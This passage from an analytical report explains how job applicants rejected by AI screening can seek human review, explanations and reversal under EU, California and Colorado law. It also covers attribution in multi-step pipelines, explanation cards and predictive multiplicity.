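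The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than the GDPR, but it covers only people who work through digital labour platforms such as Uber. These platforms organise the work itself, unlike the recruitment platforms discussed so far. Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, so a labour platform cannot avoid the duty by adding a human. The platform must name a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the decision. If it suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day this takes effect. When a worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. Article 10 separately requires a human to make any decision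 to suspend or close an account.

The directive also deals with chains of firms. Some couriers have a contract with a fleet company or another intermediary, but not with the labour platform whose app directs their work. Article 3 requires member states to give them the same level of protection as people who contract with the platform directly. Where appropriate, national law can make the two companies jointly and severally liable, so a worker can claim the full amount from either. This solves a problem that the GDPR leaves open for applicants, but it covers only intermediaries between the platform and the worker, not the supplier of the platform's software.

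Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A worker in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, and so still depends on the GDPR and existing national law. Article 11 does not help the payroll applicant in any country, because the logistics company is not a labour platform.

From January 2027, California will require businesses covered by its rules to let people opt out of automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions. Human involvement exempts a tool only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Under this test, the 1,700 are covered, and so are the 270 if the recruiter merely followed the list.

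A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it instead offers an appeal to a human reviewer, who must consider what the person submits and have the authority to overturn the decision. An applicant might well prefer an appeal, since it comes after the rejection, when the applicant knows what to object to. In hiring, an employer can also refuse the opt-out without offering an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess someone's ability to do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

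This exception depends on facts that the employer may not have. In the payroll example, the model provider retired the old version of its model three weeks before the rejection. A test of the old version would be little evidence of whether the new one works. The employer would need new test results from the platform, and the platform would have to know that the model had changed. An applicant who receives a refusal based on this exception can ask which version the employer tested, and when.

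Colorado's SB 26-189 gives people a right to seek human review after an unfavourable decision that a tool materially influenced. That threshold is lower than the GDPR's and could cover some of the 270 as well as the 1,700, because a score can influence a recruiter who also reads the CV. The state's abandoned 2024 AI Act would have required human review only "if technically feasible". Employers' duties under the new law will depend partly on the Attorney General's final rules.

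### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The GDPR text that applicants in the EU rely on may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the part on data protection is still under negotiation.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, which would remove the right "not to be subject to" an automated decision. Under that wording, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if one of the three existing exceptions applies. The Commission also wanted to add a clause to the contract exception so that a decision could count as necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

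The Commission's reason was legal certainty. A human could make almost any decision given enough time, so under a very strict reading of "necessary", the contract exception would almost never apply. An online lender that promises an answer within a minute, for example, could never use it. In its explanatory recital, the Commission states that a controller should not be prevented from automating a decision just because a human could make it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should use the least intrusive.

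EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, made the same criticism in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) and warned that automated decisions would become easier.

The change from a right to a permission matters less than the new clause on necessity. A law that lets companies automate "only where" an exception applies still forbids automation in all other cases, and the Court of Justice had already read the existing right as a prohibition in SCHUFA. At present, the applicant can challenge the employer's claim that automation was necessary by pointing out that one recruiter could have read all 2,000 applications in less than two weeks. Under the Commission's text, that would no longer defeat the claim. The employer would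 still have to show that the automated decision was necessary in some other sense, but the text does not make clear what that sense would be.

The Commission's draft left the wording of the safeguards in Article 22(3) unchanged but accidentally broke a cross-reference they depend on. Article 22(3) applies to "points (a) and (c) of paragraph 2", and the draft moved those points into paragraph 1 and removed paragraph 2. A court would probably have read the reference as the drafters intended, but an employer that wanted to refuse a review could have cited the mistake.

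The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the amendment to Article 22 from its February 2026 text, then brought back a milder version in April. EDRi welcomed the apparent removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the second text, says that several governments had asked for a compromise that kept the prohibition and its "rights-based nature". The note also keeps, in the recital, the Commission's point about necessity, that a controller should not have to show that only software could make the decision.

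By May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) had restored the right not to be subject to an automated decision. It also restated the safeguards with the correct cross-reference, as did the draft negotiating position of 22 June. The Council's approach would therefore protect the payroll applicant's human review more clearly than the Commission's, while giving the employer much the same help in justifying the automated rejection. The Council's Presidency apparently saw this as a clarification. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, does not include Article 22 in its list of ways the compromise would simplify the GDPR. It warns that more far-reaching amendments could themselves create legal uncertainty.

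Supporters of a bolder reform were disappointed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the Council was cutting the Commission's changes to the law, expanding the recitals and leaving more to the regulators who had interpreted the GDPR too strictly. This criticism is of the whole package, but it fits Article 22 fairly well. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding as its articles are, so an employer that relied on one could not be certain of winning.

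Two other parts of the package affect the same applicant. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse data requests that people make for purposes other than data protection. An employer could have used this to refuse someone who wanted their score to challenge a rejection. The Council's drafts instead require the employer to demonstrate an "abusive intention". The Commission also proposed that information should not count as personal data for a company that cannot identify the person concerned. A model provider that receives CVs without names might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council decided to keep the existing definition.

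The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Its account of Germany's objections covers cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, but does not mention automated decisions. The October position differs from the June draft. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a new article on AI training, which the Presidency had rejected in June, so the October text is the one to use for the exact wording of Article 22.

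The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign website GDPR-OMNIBUS. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says that a joint committee draft from June largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions. In November, the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study had found that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

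Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it can begin negotiations with the Council and the Commission. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reports that national leaders asked in March for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026. This one will miss that deadline. In December 2026, Article 22 still applies as the Court of Justice interpreted it in SCHUFA, and an employer cannot yet use any of the drafts to justify rejecting 1,700 people without reading their applications.

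## Getting an explanation when the deployer did not build the system

A human review helps most when the applicant knows what to object to. The payroll applicant may have learned from the employer that the score was 64 and the cut-off 70. Finding out why the score was 64 is harder, because the employer only rents the system. The platform wrote the instructions to the language model, and another company trained the model.

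EU law contains two rights to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR already applies, but mainly to decisions without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person took part, although it is doubtful whether a rejected applicant can use it before December 2027.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask a controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The GDPR does not define "meaningful", and Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores did not settle what it means either. The Court of Justice answered that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

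A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company. CK's credit score was nevertheless good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). CK went to the Austrian data protection authority. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court then found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information.

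Even after that finding, CK did not get an explanation. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* describes how the company gave only limited details and the matter passed to Vienna's city authority, which had to enforce the court's order. The authority thought the company had done enough. CK challenged that view in Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

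The Court held that a controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A general leaflet about credit scoring would not be enough, because it describes what the company usually does rather than what it did in CK's case.

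Handing over the formula would not be enough either. CK would learn nothing from a formula such as 300 + 12a − 40b without knowing what a and b meant, the values the company had used and the score the operator wanted. Even with that information, CK might struggle to follow the formula for a real scoring system, which may have hundreds of terms. The Court also rejected a detailed description of every step, since few people could follow one. It suggested that a controller could instead explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

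A few sentences might be enough for the payroll applicant. The employer could explain that the platform sent the whole CV to a language model with instructions to rate it against the job description, that the model gave it 64, and that the employer rejects everyone below 70. It could add that the same CV without the fourteen-month gap scored 72. The employer would not need to describe the model's billions of internal settings, which nobody could read as reasons.

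Comparing the score with and without the gap requires a test that the employer probably cannot run. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain a score it had calculated by its own method, whereas the logistics company, as the controller, has to explain a score that came from the platform's instructions and someone else's model. The platform has to help only "insofar as this is possible".

The right clearly covers the 1,700 applicants whom nobody reviewed, but it is less certain that it covers the 270 whom a recruiter rejected after seeing their scores. The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" for solely automated decisions, so it could be argued that other profiling may also need an explanation. The 2025 ruling does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

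### When a firm pleads trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA before it, relied on trade secrets to justify withholding details. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) summarises the Court of Justice's judgment. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which balances the rights and interests at issue and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court held that national law cannot fix the outcome in advance.

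An employer therefore cannot end the correspondence by calling the scoring method proprietary. The applicant can ask whether the employer has submitted the information to the data protection authority. But a regulator or court may take months or years to weigh the interests, and the employer will fill the payroll job long before then.

The procedure also assumes that the controller has the secret. The logistics company has never seen the platform's instructions to the model, and its contract with the platform may treat them as confidential. The platform reaches the model through a paid interface and has no copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces. The judgment does not address a controller that has nothing to submit. Still, the GDPR requires controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. A regulator could reasonably conclude that an employer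 broke this rule by renting a system that nobody would explain to it.

Since the Court does not require a formula, the dispute is more likely to be about the platform's written instructions to the model than about the model's weights. The instructions might fit on a page and include a preference for "continuous relevant experience", which would explain a good deal about the score of 64. But a competitor could easily copy them. An authority could protect both the applicant's interest in an explanation and the platform's interest in secrecy by requiring the employer to tell the applicant which criteria the instructions contain, without disclosing the full text.

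### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

The European Union's *Article 86*, part of the AI Act, gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision if several conditions are met:

- **The decision:** a deployer made it on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. The system need not have made the decision alone.
- **The system:** Annex III of the Act lists it. Annex III includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Article 86 leaves out the annex's second category, which concerns critical infrastructure.
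- **The effect:** the decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- **The duty:** the deployer must explain what part the AI system played and what the "main elements of the decision" were.

The applicant's own view counts in deciding whether the impact is adverse, so this condition is fairly easy to meet. An applicant who believes they were discriminated against because of a career gap spent caring for a parent can say so in the request, and does not have to prove discrimination to get an explanation.

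Article 86 applies even if a human took part in the decision, so it should cover the 270 applicants whom the recruiter rejected as well as the 1,700. The employer would have to tell the 270 whether the score set the order in which the recruiter saw them, for example, and what else the recruiter considered. It could not refuse by saying that a person made the final choice.

Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide the right elsewhere (Article 86(3)). The 1,700 can already use the GDPR, so Article 86 would add little for them, except perhaps a clearer account of where the score entered the procedure. Article 86(2) also allows exceptions in EU or national law.

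The article places no duty on the platform or the model provider. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, criticises this because the firm with the best access to the system's internals has no duty to the affected person. Mahale also interprets the two things the deployer must explain narrowly, so that neither covers how the system produced its output. On that reading, the employer could meet its duty by saying that the applicant scored 64, that the cut-off was 70 and that no recruiter read the application. A court might require more, because when a score alone determines the outcome, the main reasons for the score are arguably also "main elements of the decision".

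### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, though Article 113 lists parts that start earlier or later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of July's amendments, added new delays, including moving the start of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Those sections contain the platform's duties to keep technical documentation (Article 11), build in automatic logging (Article 12) and give deployers usable instructions (Article 13).

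Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the text of the delay does not mention. Mahale therefore argues that the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, about sixteen months before anyone has to keep the records that could support an explanation. The law firm Steptoe's summary does not discuss Article 86, but it supports the general point that the amendments left other start dates unchanged. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were missing. That also fits Mahale's reading, since an employer can tell an applicant how it used a score without either.

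Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2) is the rule that makes a recruitment system high-risk. Article 6 is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so its classification rules also start in December 2027. An employer can argue that until then no system is legally "high-risk" under Annex III, so Article 86 is in force but has nothing to apply to. The amendments exempted one paragraph of Article 6, on the Commission's guidelines, from the delay, which suggests that the drafters considered each paragraph separately and meant to postpone the classification itself.

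Mahale could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list is already public. Even if that is right, the employer can rely on the amended Article 111(2), which exempts systems on the market before December 2027 unless their designs change significantly after that. Any system that rejected someone in 2026 was in use before that date. The exemption covers deployers as well as platforms and, as worded, applies to the whole Act, not only Chapter III.

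A private employer therefore has a defence whether or not the system is high-risk yet. Article 86 does not cover a system that is not yet high-risk, and Article 111(2) exempts the employer for now if it already is. The applicant's best reply is that the recital on Article 111(2) describes a grace period for providers that need time to certify their products, and that an employer needs no certificate to tell one person the reasons for a decision. A court might accept this, but the wording of the article favours the employer. Public bodies have a weaker defence, because Article 111(2) requires deployers of systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

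Until a court decides, the applicant can mention Article 86 in the letter but should base the request on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Because of the GDPR right, the practical part of Mahale's argument still holds, regardless of when Article 86 starts to apply. People can already demand explanations of automated decisions, but the AI Act does not yet require the platform to log how it reached those decisions.

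### What reaches the employer

In their study of AI recruitment, Punzi and colleagues trace how information should pass from firm to firm. At each step, the AI Act requires one firm to give the next certain information, but some of what the applicant needs can be lost.

| Who informs whom | What the AI Act requires | When it applies | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider to platform | A general description of the model, how it was developed and where its data came from | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market then | How the model treats a particular feature of a CV |
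| Model provider to platform, by written agreement | The information, technical access and help that the platform needs to comply | December 2027 | Anything the agreement leaves out |
| Platform to employer | Instructions for use, including information for interpreting the output | December 2027 | The reasons for one applicant's score |
| Employer to applicant | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | Disputed | Whatever the employer never received |

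The model provider must write two sets of documents. The fuller set, under Annex XI, explains the training process and the reasons for the main design choices, but only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can see it. The platform gets the shorter set, under Annex XII. Punzi and colleagues argue that the platform needs some of the fuller information to show that its own product complies. They add that the EU's Code of Practice for model providers hardly changes this, because the code is voluntary and its standard documentation form largely follows the same division.

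Written agreements between the firms could fill the gap. The amended Article 25(4) now expressly names suppliers of AI models among those that must make such agreements, which must cover what the platform needs to comply fully. Regulation 2026/1744 also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. When Punzi and colleagues wrote, though, the AI Office had not published the template contract terms that the Act encourages it to develop. A small platform negotiating with a large model provider may have to accept whatever terms the provider offers.

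Even detailed documents might not have helped the payroll applicant. The model provider may never have tested the new version on CVs with long career gaps, in which case its general description would not mention the eight-point drop in their scores. The platform was better placed to notice the drop because it knew employers would use the model to score CVs.

Punzi and colleagues offer platforms a checklist of 94 legal requirements and 488 questions. One question is which changes in other companies' systems, such as model updates, could cause errors. Another is which features of a candidate the platform assumes will predict performance. A platform can investigate this with an ablation test, in which it removes one feature from a CV and sees how the score changes. This works even with a closed model, since the platform only needs to send the altered CV through the usual interface. With an open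 model, it could also analyse the model directly.

The checklist was developed with staff of Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, and has not yet been tested in real use. No job applicants took part. It lists what a conscientious platform would record but does not show how many platforms do so. Without tests like these, the employer can give the applicant the score, the cut-off and a summary of the platform's instructions for use, but can only guess why the score was 64.

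### Which step caused the score

In the payroll example, the platform calls the model once, but other systems divide the work between several calls, searches and software tools. Punzi and colleagues describe a recruitment pipeline that extracts facts from a CV, converts them into a form software can compare, scores the applicant and builds a shortlist. Suppose one step summarises the applicant's time as a carer as "unemployed", and a later step lowers the score for unemployment. The application would have passed if either step had worked differently, so asking which single step was to blame is misleading.

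Mahale shows that even a simple chain can mislead someone who investigates it. The chain is a planted example, not a deployed system. Mahale chose its rules in advance and so knew which steps mattered. The chain has four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1. The second step looks something up. The fourth takes an action that matches the lookup's result nine times out of ten and is the opposite the rest of the time. The final outcome is the average of the lookup and the action, and the first and third steps affect nothing.

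In the recorded run, the lookup and the action both produced 1, so the outcome was 1. An investigator might repeat one step at a time and measure how much the outcome changes on average. The later steps can either use new random numbers or reuse those from the original run.

| Step | Its real role | Average change if later steps choose afresh | Average change if later steps reuse the original random numbers |
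|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| Lookup | Decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Third | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| Action | Carries out the result | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the later steps run again whenever the investigator repeats the first step, the first step looks exactly as important as the lookup. The repeated lookup returns 0 half the time, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, and the investigator blames the first step, which had no effect. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so repeating the test more often does not help.

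Reusing the original random numbers separates the idle steps from the lookup in this run. But in about one run in ten, the action does the opposite of the lookup. The two then cancel out, so the decisive lookup's measured effect is exactly zero. Changing only the lookup while holding the action fixed moves the outcome by 0.25, so the lookup mattered. An employer that measured zero effect for a step could not safely tell the applicant that the step had played no part.

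Two sound methods may also identify different steps because they address different questions. Mahale compared the new measure with an existing rule for finding when the outcome became settled. In all 60 runs, the existing rule identified the action, while the new measure identified the lookup in 52. An explanation such as "the scoring step decided your application" should therefore also state whether that step created the problem or only passed it on.

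A platform cannot always find out what happened by running the application again. Mahale cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same prompt to a model 1,000 times with the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, and got 80 different answers. The answers first diverged at the 103rd token (a word or part of a word). They differed because of how the servers group requests when they are busy, and special software removed the differences. A payroll applicant who scored 64 in the evening might score 66 the next morning, with no change in the CV or the model.

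Good records would help, but the AI Act will not guarantee them. Article 12 will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it specifies the minimum content of those logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A recruitment platform can decide how much detail to log. The Commission has asked for a technical standard on logging, but its request mostly refers to Article 12. A draft standard was open for comment until 20 August 2026 and may be more specific.

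The logs may also disappear early or be scattered among several firms. The platform must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but logs need to be kept for only six months. Each firm must keep only the logs under its own control, so the employer might hold the score, the platform the instructions and the model provider the record of the request. Mahale proposes recording every step's order, input, output, model version and random numbers, and noting which firm holds which part. Recording how the random numbers arose takes almost no effort if the platform plans for it, but nobody can add that information afterwards. No company has yet tried to follow the proposal.

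### What an explanation card would add

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice suggested that a company could say how different data would have changed the result. This resembles what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar case that would have had a different outcome. People can understand such explanations easily, but they can misunderstand them almost as easily.

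*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in the bank. A bank refuses this person a loan and says that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. The applicant plans to save the extra $10,000 over two years, helped by a higher salary. This plan assumes that $14,000 will still be enough when the applicant is 34 and earns more, and that the bank's system would also approve the loan with a balance of $15,000. If the system is complicated, any of these assumptions may be false, and the applicant would not learn this from the explanation.

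An explanation card would state the range within which its advice holds. The researchers made one for a simple system trained on German credit data. It advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. Any larger amount also works, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The researchers prove that without such a range around either the suggested case or the original one, a counterfactual gives people no reliable information about how the system behaves.

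With the card, the firm that supplies the explanation has to test how far the explanation holds, instead of leaving that work to the affected person. Günther and colleagues suggest that a provider could give cards to deployers under Article 13 of the AI Act, who could then use them to answer people under Article 86. They designed the cards for data in tables, with separate columns for income, age and so on, and they leave tests with users to future research. A CV is free text, so a platform would have to choose which changes to the text to try.

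For the payroll applicant, a card might report that removing the career gap raised the score above 70 in 18 of 20 repeated runs, while shortening the gap to six months did so in only 5. It might add that explaining the gap made no difference. Only the platform could easily produce this card, because it has both the instructions and access to the model, but the employer would have to pass it on. The card would also need to name the model version. Once the model provider retires that version, the platform has to repeat the tests before it can give the same explanation to the next applicant.

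## What evidence can overturn a decision

An explanation card might show that the applicant's score would rise above 70 without the career gap, but that wouldn't show the rejection was a mistake. The employer can accept every figure on the card and still reply that 64 was the right score. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: errors in the input data, relevant facts the system didn't use, and disagreement among equally good models.

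### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

An employer wants to know whether an applicant would do the payroll job well, but it cannot observe this when it decides. Let y be 1 if the applicant would do the job well and 0 if not. Let x be the facts in the application and x̃ the system's record of them. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with this application would do the job well, and p̂ the model's estimate of it. The cut-off τ reflects how much risk of a bad choice the employer accepts. A decision of 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject".

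| Decision | Definition | For the payroll applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d* = y | Accept if this person would in fact do the job well |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | Accept if more than 70% of people with this application would do the job well |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | Reject, because 0.64 is below 0.70 |

A decision d̂(x̃) is normatively contestable if it differs from d* and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). Suppose an employer sets its cut-off at a 70% chance of doing the job well, but rejects an applicant when 75% of people with the same application would do the job well. The rejection is epistemically contestable. If this applicant would do the job well, the rejection is also normatively contestable. If another applicant has only a 60% chance but would have been excellent, rejecting them is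 normatively contestable but not epistemically contestable, because the employer drew the right conclusion from the application.

"Normatively" here means judged by the employer's own aims, whether or not they are morally right. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this standard because people settle most disputes by negotiation, and an employer that wants good staff should want to correct its mistakes. The standard leaves out complaints about fairness. If career gaps did predict slightly worse payroll work, a lower score could be epistemically correct, and the applicant would have to argue discrimination instead.

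The definitions fit the automatic cut-off better than the final choice, because any number of the 2,000 applicants can score above 70 but only one can get the job. The definitions also treat the score as a probability, and perhaps nobody has checked whether about 70% of people who score 70 do the job well. Asking the model for a probability may not solve this. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), which asked a model for freelancers' "hiring probability", notes that this wording could bring in other factors, such as whether the freelancer would accept the project.

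### Why an odd explanation is not enough

Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common ways to explain a model's output:

- A **counterfactual explanation**, as on an explanation card, gives a similar case with a different outcome.
- **LIME** makes many small changes to a person's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, so that each weight shows which way a feature pushed the score.
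- An **anchor** is a set of conditions, such as "career gap over twelve months", under which the decision almost never changes in similar cases.

People can check such explanations against common sense. In an example built on German credit data, a model refused someone a loan of 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. Asking for more money should not make a loan safer, so the model seems faulty. It was right in only 68% of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. But the mistake could be approving 1,382 rather than refusing 1,344.

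For a simpler example, suppose a lender should accept people with at least a 50% chance of repaying a loan, but its faulty model accepts only those with a chance between 25% and 75%. The model rejects someone with a 20% chance and accepts someone with a 26% chance. These two people are so similar that it seems they should get the same decision, so the model must be wrong about one of them. Its error was accepting the second person, which gives the first no grounds for a loan.

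Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a counterfactual conflicts with a common-sense rule, and the rule is correct near the person's case, then some decision near that case is wrong. The same holds for an anchor if it overlaps enough with the rule. A conflict with LIME shows only that some estimate nearby is inaccurate, which may not affect any decision. Common-sense rules can also be wrong. For example, a rule that a one-year age difference shouldn't matter fails for applicants aged 17 and 18, whom a lender has good reason to treat differently.

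In the payroll example, the CV scores 64 with the career gap and 72 without it. The applicant might argue that caring for a parent is irrelevant to payroll skills, so both versions should get the same decision. The employer could agree and conclude that it should have rejected both.

Earlier researchers expected more from explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, partly to help people contest decisions under the GDPR. Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that people could find a model's errors by comparing explanations with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues object that the 2017 proposal did not establish when a challenge should succeed, and that the errors people find by checking explanations against their intuitions may not affect their own case.

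Henin and Le Métayer's 2021 system, Algocate, generated arguments for and against a decision from a set of norms, so the dispute was about whether the decision was justified rather than how the model worked. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this idea sound but hard to apply, because someone must first write out all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. *Justifiability and AI* develops the distinction between explaining and justifying a decision. It compares justification to an appeal court's review, in which the court can find good reasons for a decision other than the original ones.

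### Wrong input data

Suppose the platform's software dropped a payroll certificate when extracting the CV's text, and the complete CV scores 73. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the rejection is epistemically contestable if the model decides correctly when its data are correct. The employer can hardly deny that it does, because it relies on the same model for every other applicant. The applicant must show both that the data were wrong and that correcting them changes the decision. If the complete CV scored 67, the rejection would stand despite the error.

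To find out what evidence could overturn a decision, applicants need what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, which lets an applicant submit a limited number of altered inputs and see the model's output for each. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to this, but acknowledge that such access could expose company secrets.

The applicant can prove that the certificate exists, and the employer has the uploaded CV and the score. Probably only the platform has the exact text it sent to the model. It would have to give the applicant that text, through the employer, and score a corrected copy with the same version of the model. If the model provider has retired that version, nobody else in the chain can repeat the test exactly.

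Comparing two single scores from a language model can be misleading, because the same CV can score differently from one run to the next. Providers may also update models without notice, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns. Some also store answers and return them when the same request comes again, which makes a model look more consistent than it is. If the original text scored from 60 to 74 in twenty runs, a single 73 for the corrected text would prove little. The platform should run both versions many times and compare the results.

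A what-if test should also report scores, not just whether each version passed. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and found that scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did. The models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions, so asking a model to explain its score cannot replace a what-if test.

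### Evidence the system never considered

Suppose the applicant ran the monthly payroll for a small charity while caring for the parent, but left this off the CV. The system may have assessed the CV correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues call new facts "overruling evidence" if they would reverse the epistemically correct decision, so that the decision based on the original information, d(x), differs from the decision that also includes the new facts, d(x, e). Their argument relies on Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available.

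The paper supports this claim with a theorem that perfect use of more information never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The proof works only when the cut-off is 0.5. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so an employer accepts only applicants with at least a 70% chance of doing the job well. If each of 100 applicants has a 72% chance, the employer accepts them all, including 28 who will not do well. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with an 84% chance and 50 with a 60% chance. The employer now rejects the second group, 30 of whom would have done well, and accepts the first, 8 of whom will not, so it makes 38 mistakes instead of 28.

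The employer is still better off by its own standard. A cut-off of 0.7 makes sense if accepting an unsuitable person has a weight of 7 and rejecting a suitable one has a weight of 3. With those weights, the weighted total of mistakes falls from 28 × 7 = 196 to 8 × 7 + 30 × 3 = 146. The argument for considering new evidence therefore still holds when the employer weighs mistakes by how serious they are.

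The applicant holds this evidence, and the employer can act on it without help from the platform or the model provider. The applicant needs to know which criteria and information the system used and have a way to submit more information. The applicant must also explain why the charity work matters, because the employer has no tested way to predict how every possible new fact would change someone's chances. A language model could score the CV again with the charity work added, but the new score would be only another estimate.

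Employers should also distinguish missing evidence from evidence of poor work. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested rules for doing this on 540 computer-generated interview answers. The system could reject an answer only if it showed clearly deficient practice, and it deferred the decision when information was missing. In the final test of 216 answers, the full procedure reached a decision on 85% and disagreed with the reference judgment on 3.8% of those. A simpler scoring method disagreed on 2% but decided only 71% of the answers. AI helped to produce the reference judgments, so these figures are weak evidence about real hiring. The distinction still applies to the payroll employer, whose cut-off can reject someone for not mentioning payroll software just as it rejects someone who used it badly.

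### Disagreement among equally good models

Developers make some choices for no strong reason, such as which random numbers to start training with. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that small changes in training medical AI models altered the predictions for individual patients, although the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

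Researchers call the group of equally good models a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses a common definition, in which the set includes every model whose test error exceeds a reference model's by at most a small amount ε. Freiesleben and colleagues instead require the models to come from the same selection process, with the same data and performance standard, so that the models all reflect the developers' knowledge of the subject and are similarly accurate.

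Suppose the platform had trained its own scoring model, and then trained 50 more by the same process. Of these, 18 would accept the payroll applicant and 32 would reject them. Nobody knows the epistemically correct decision, but it must be one or the other. If it is to accept, 64% of the models are wrong, and if it is to reject, 36% are wrong. So at least 36% are wrong in either case. In symbols:

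P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}, estimated here as min(18/50, 32/50) = 0.36.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The model that rejected the applicant is a random draw from this process, and the employer has no good reason to think it better than the others.
- The platform drew the 50 comparison models independently and at random, without regard to the applicant's data.
- The applicant's data contain no errors.

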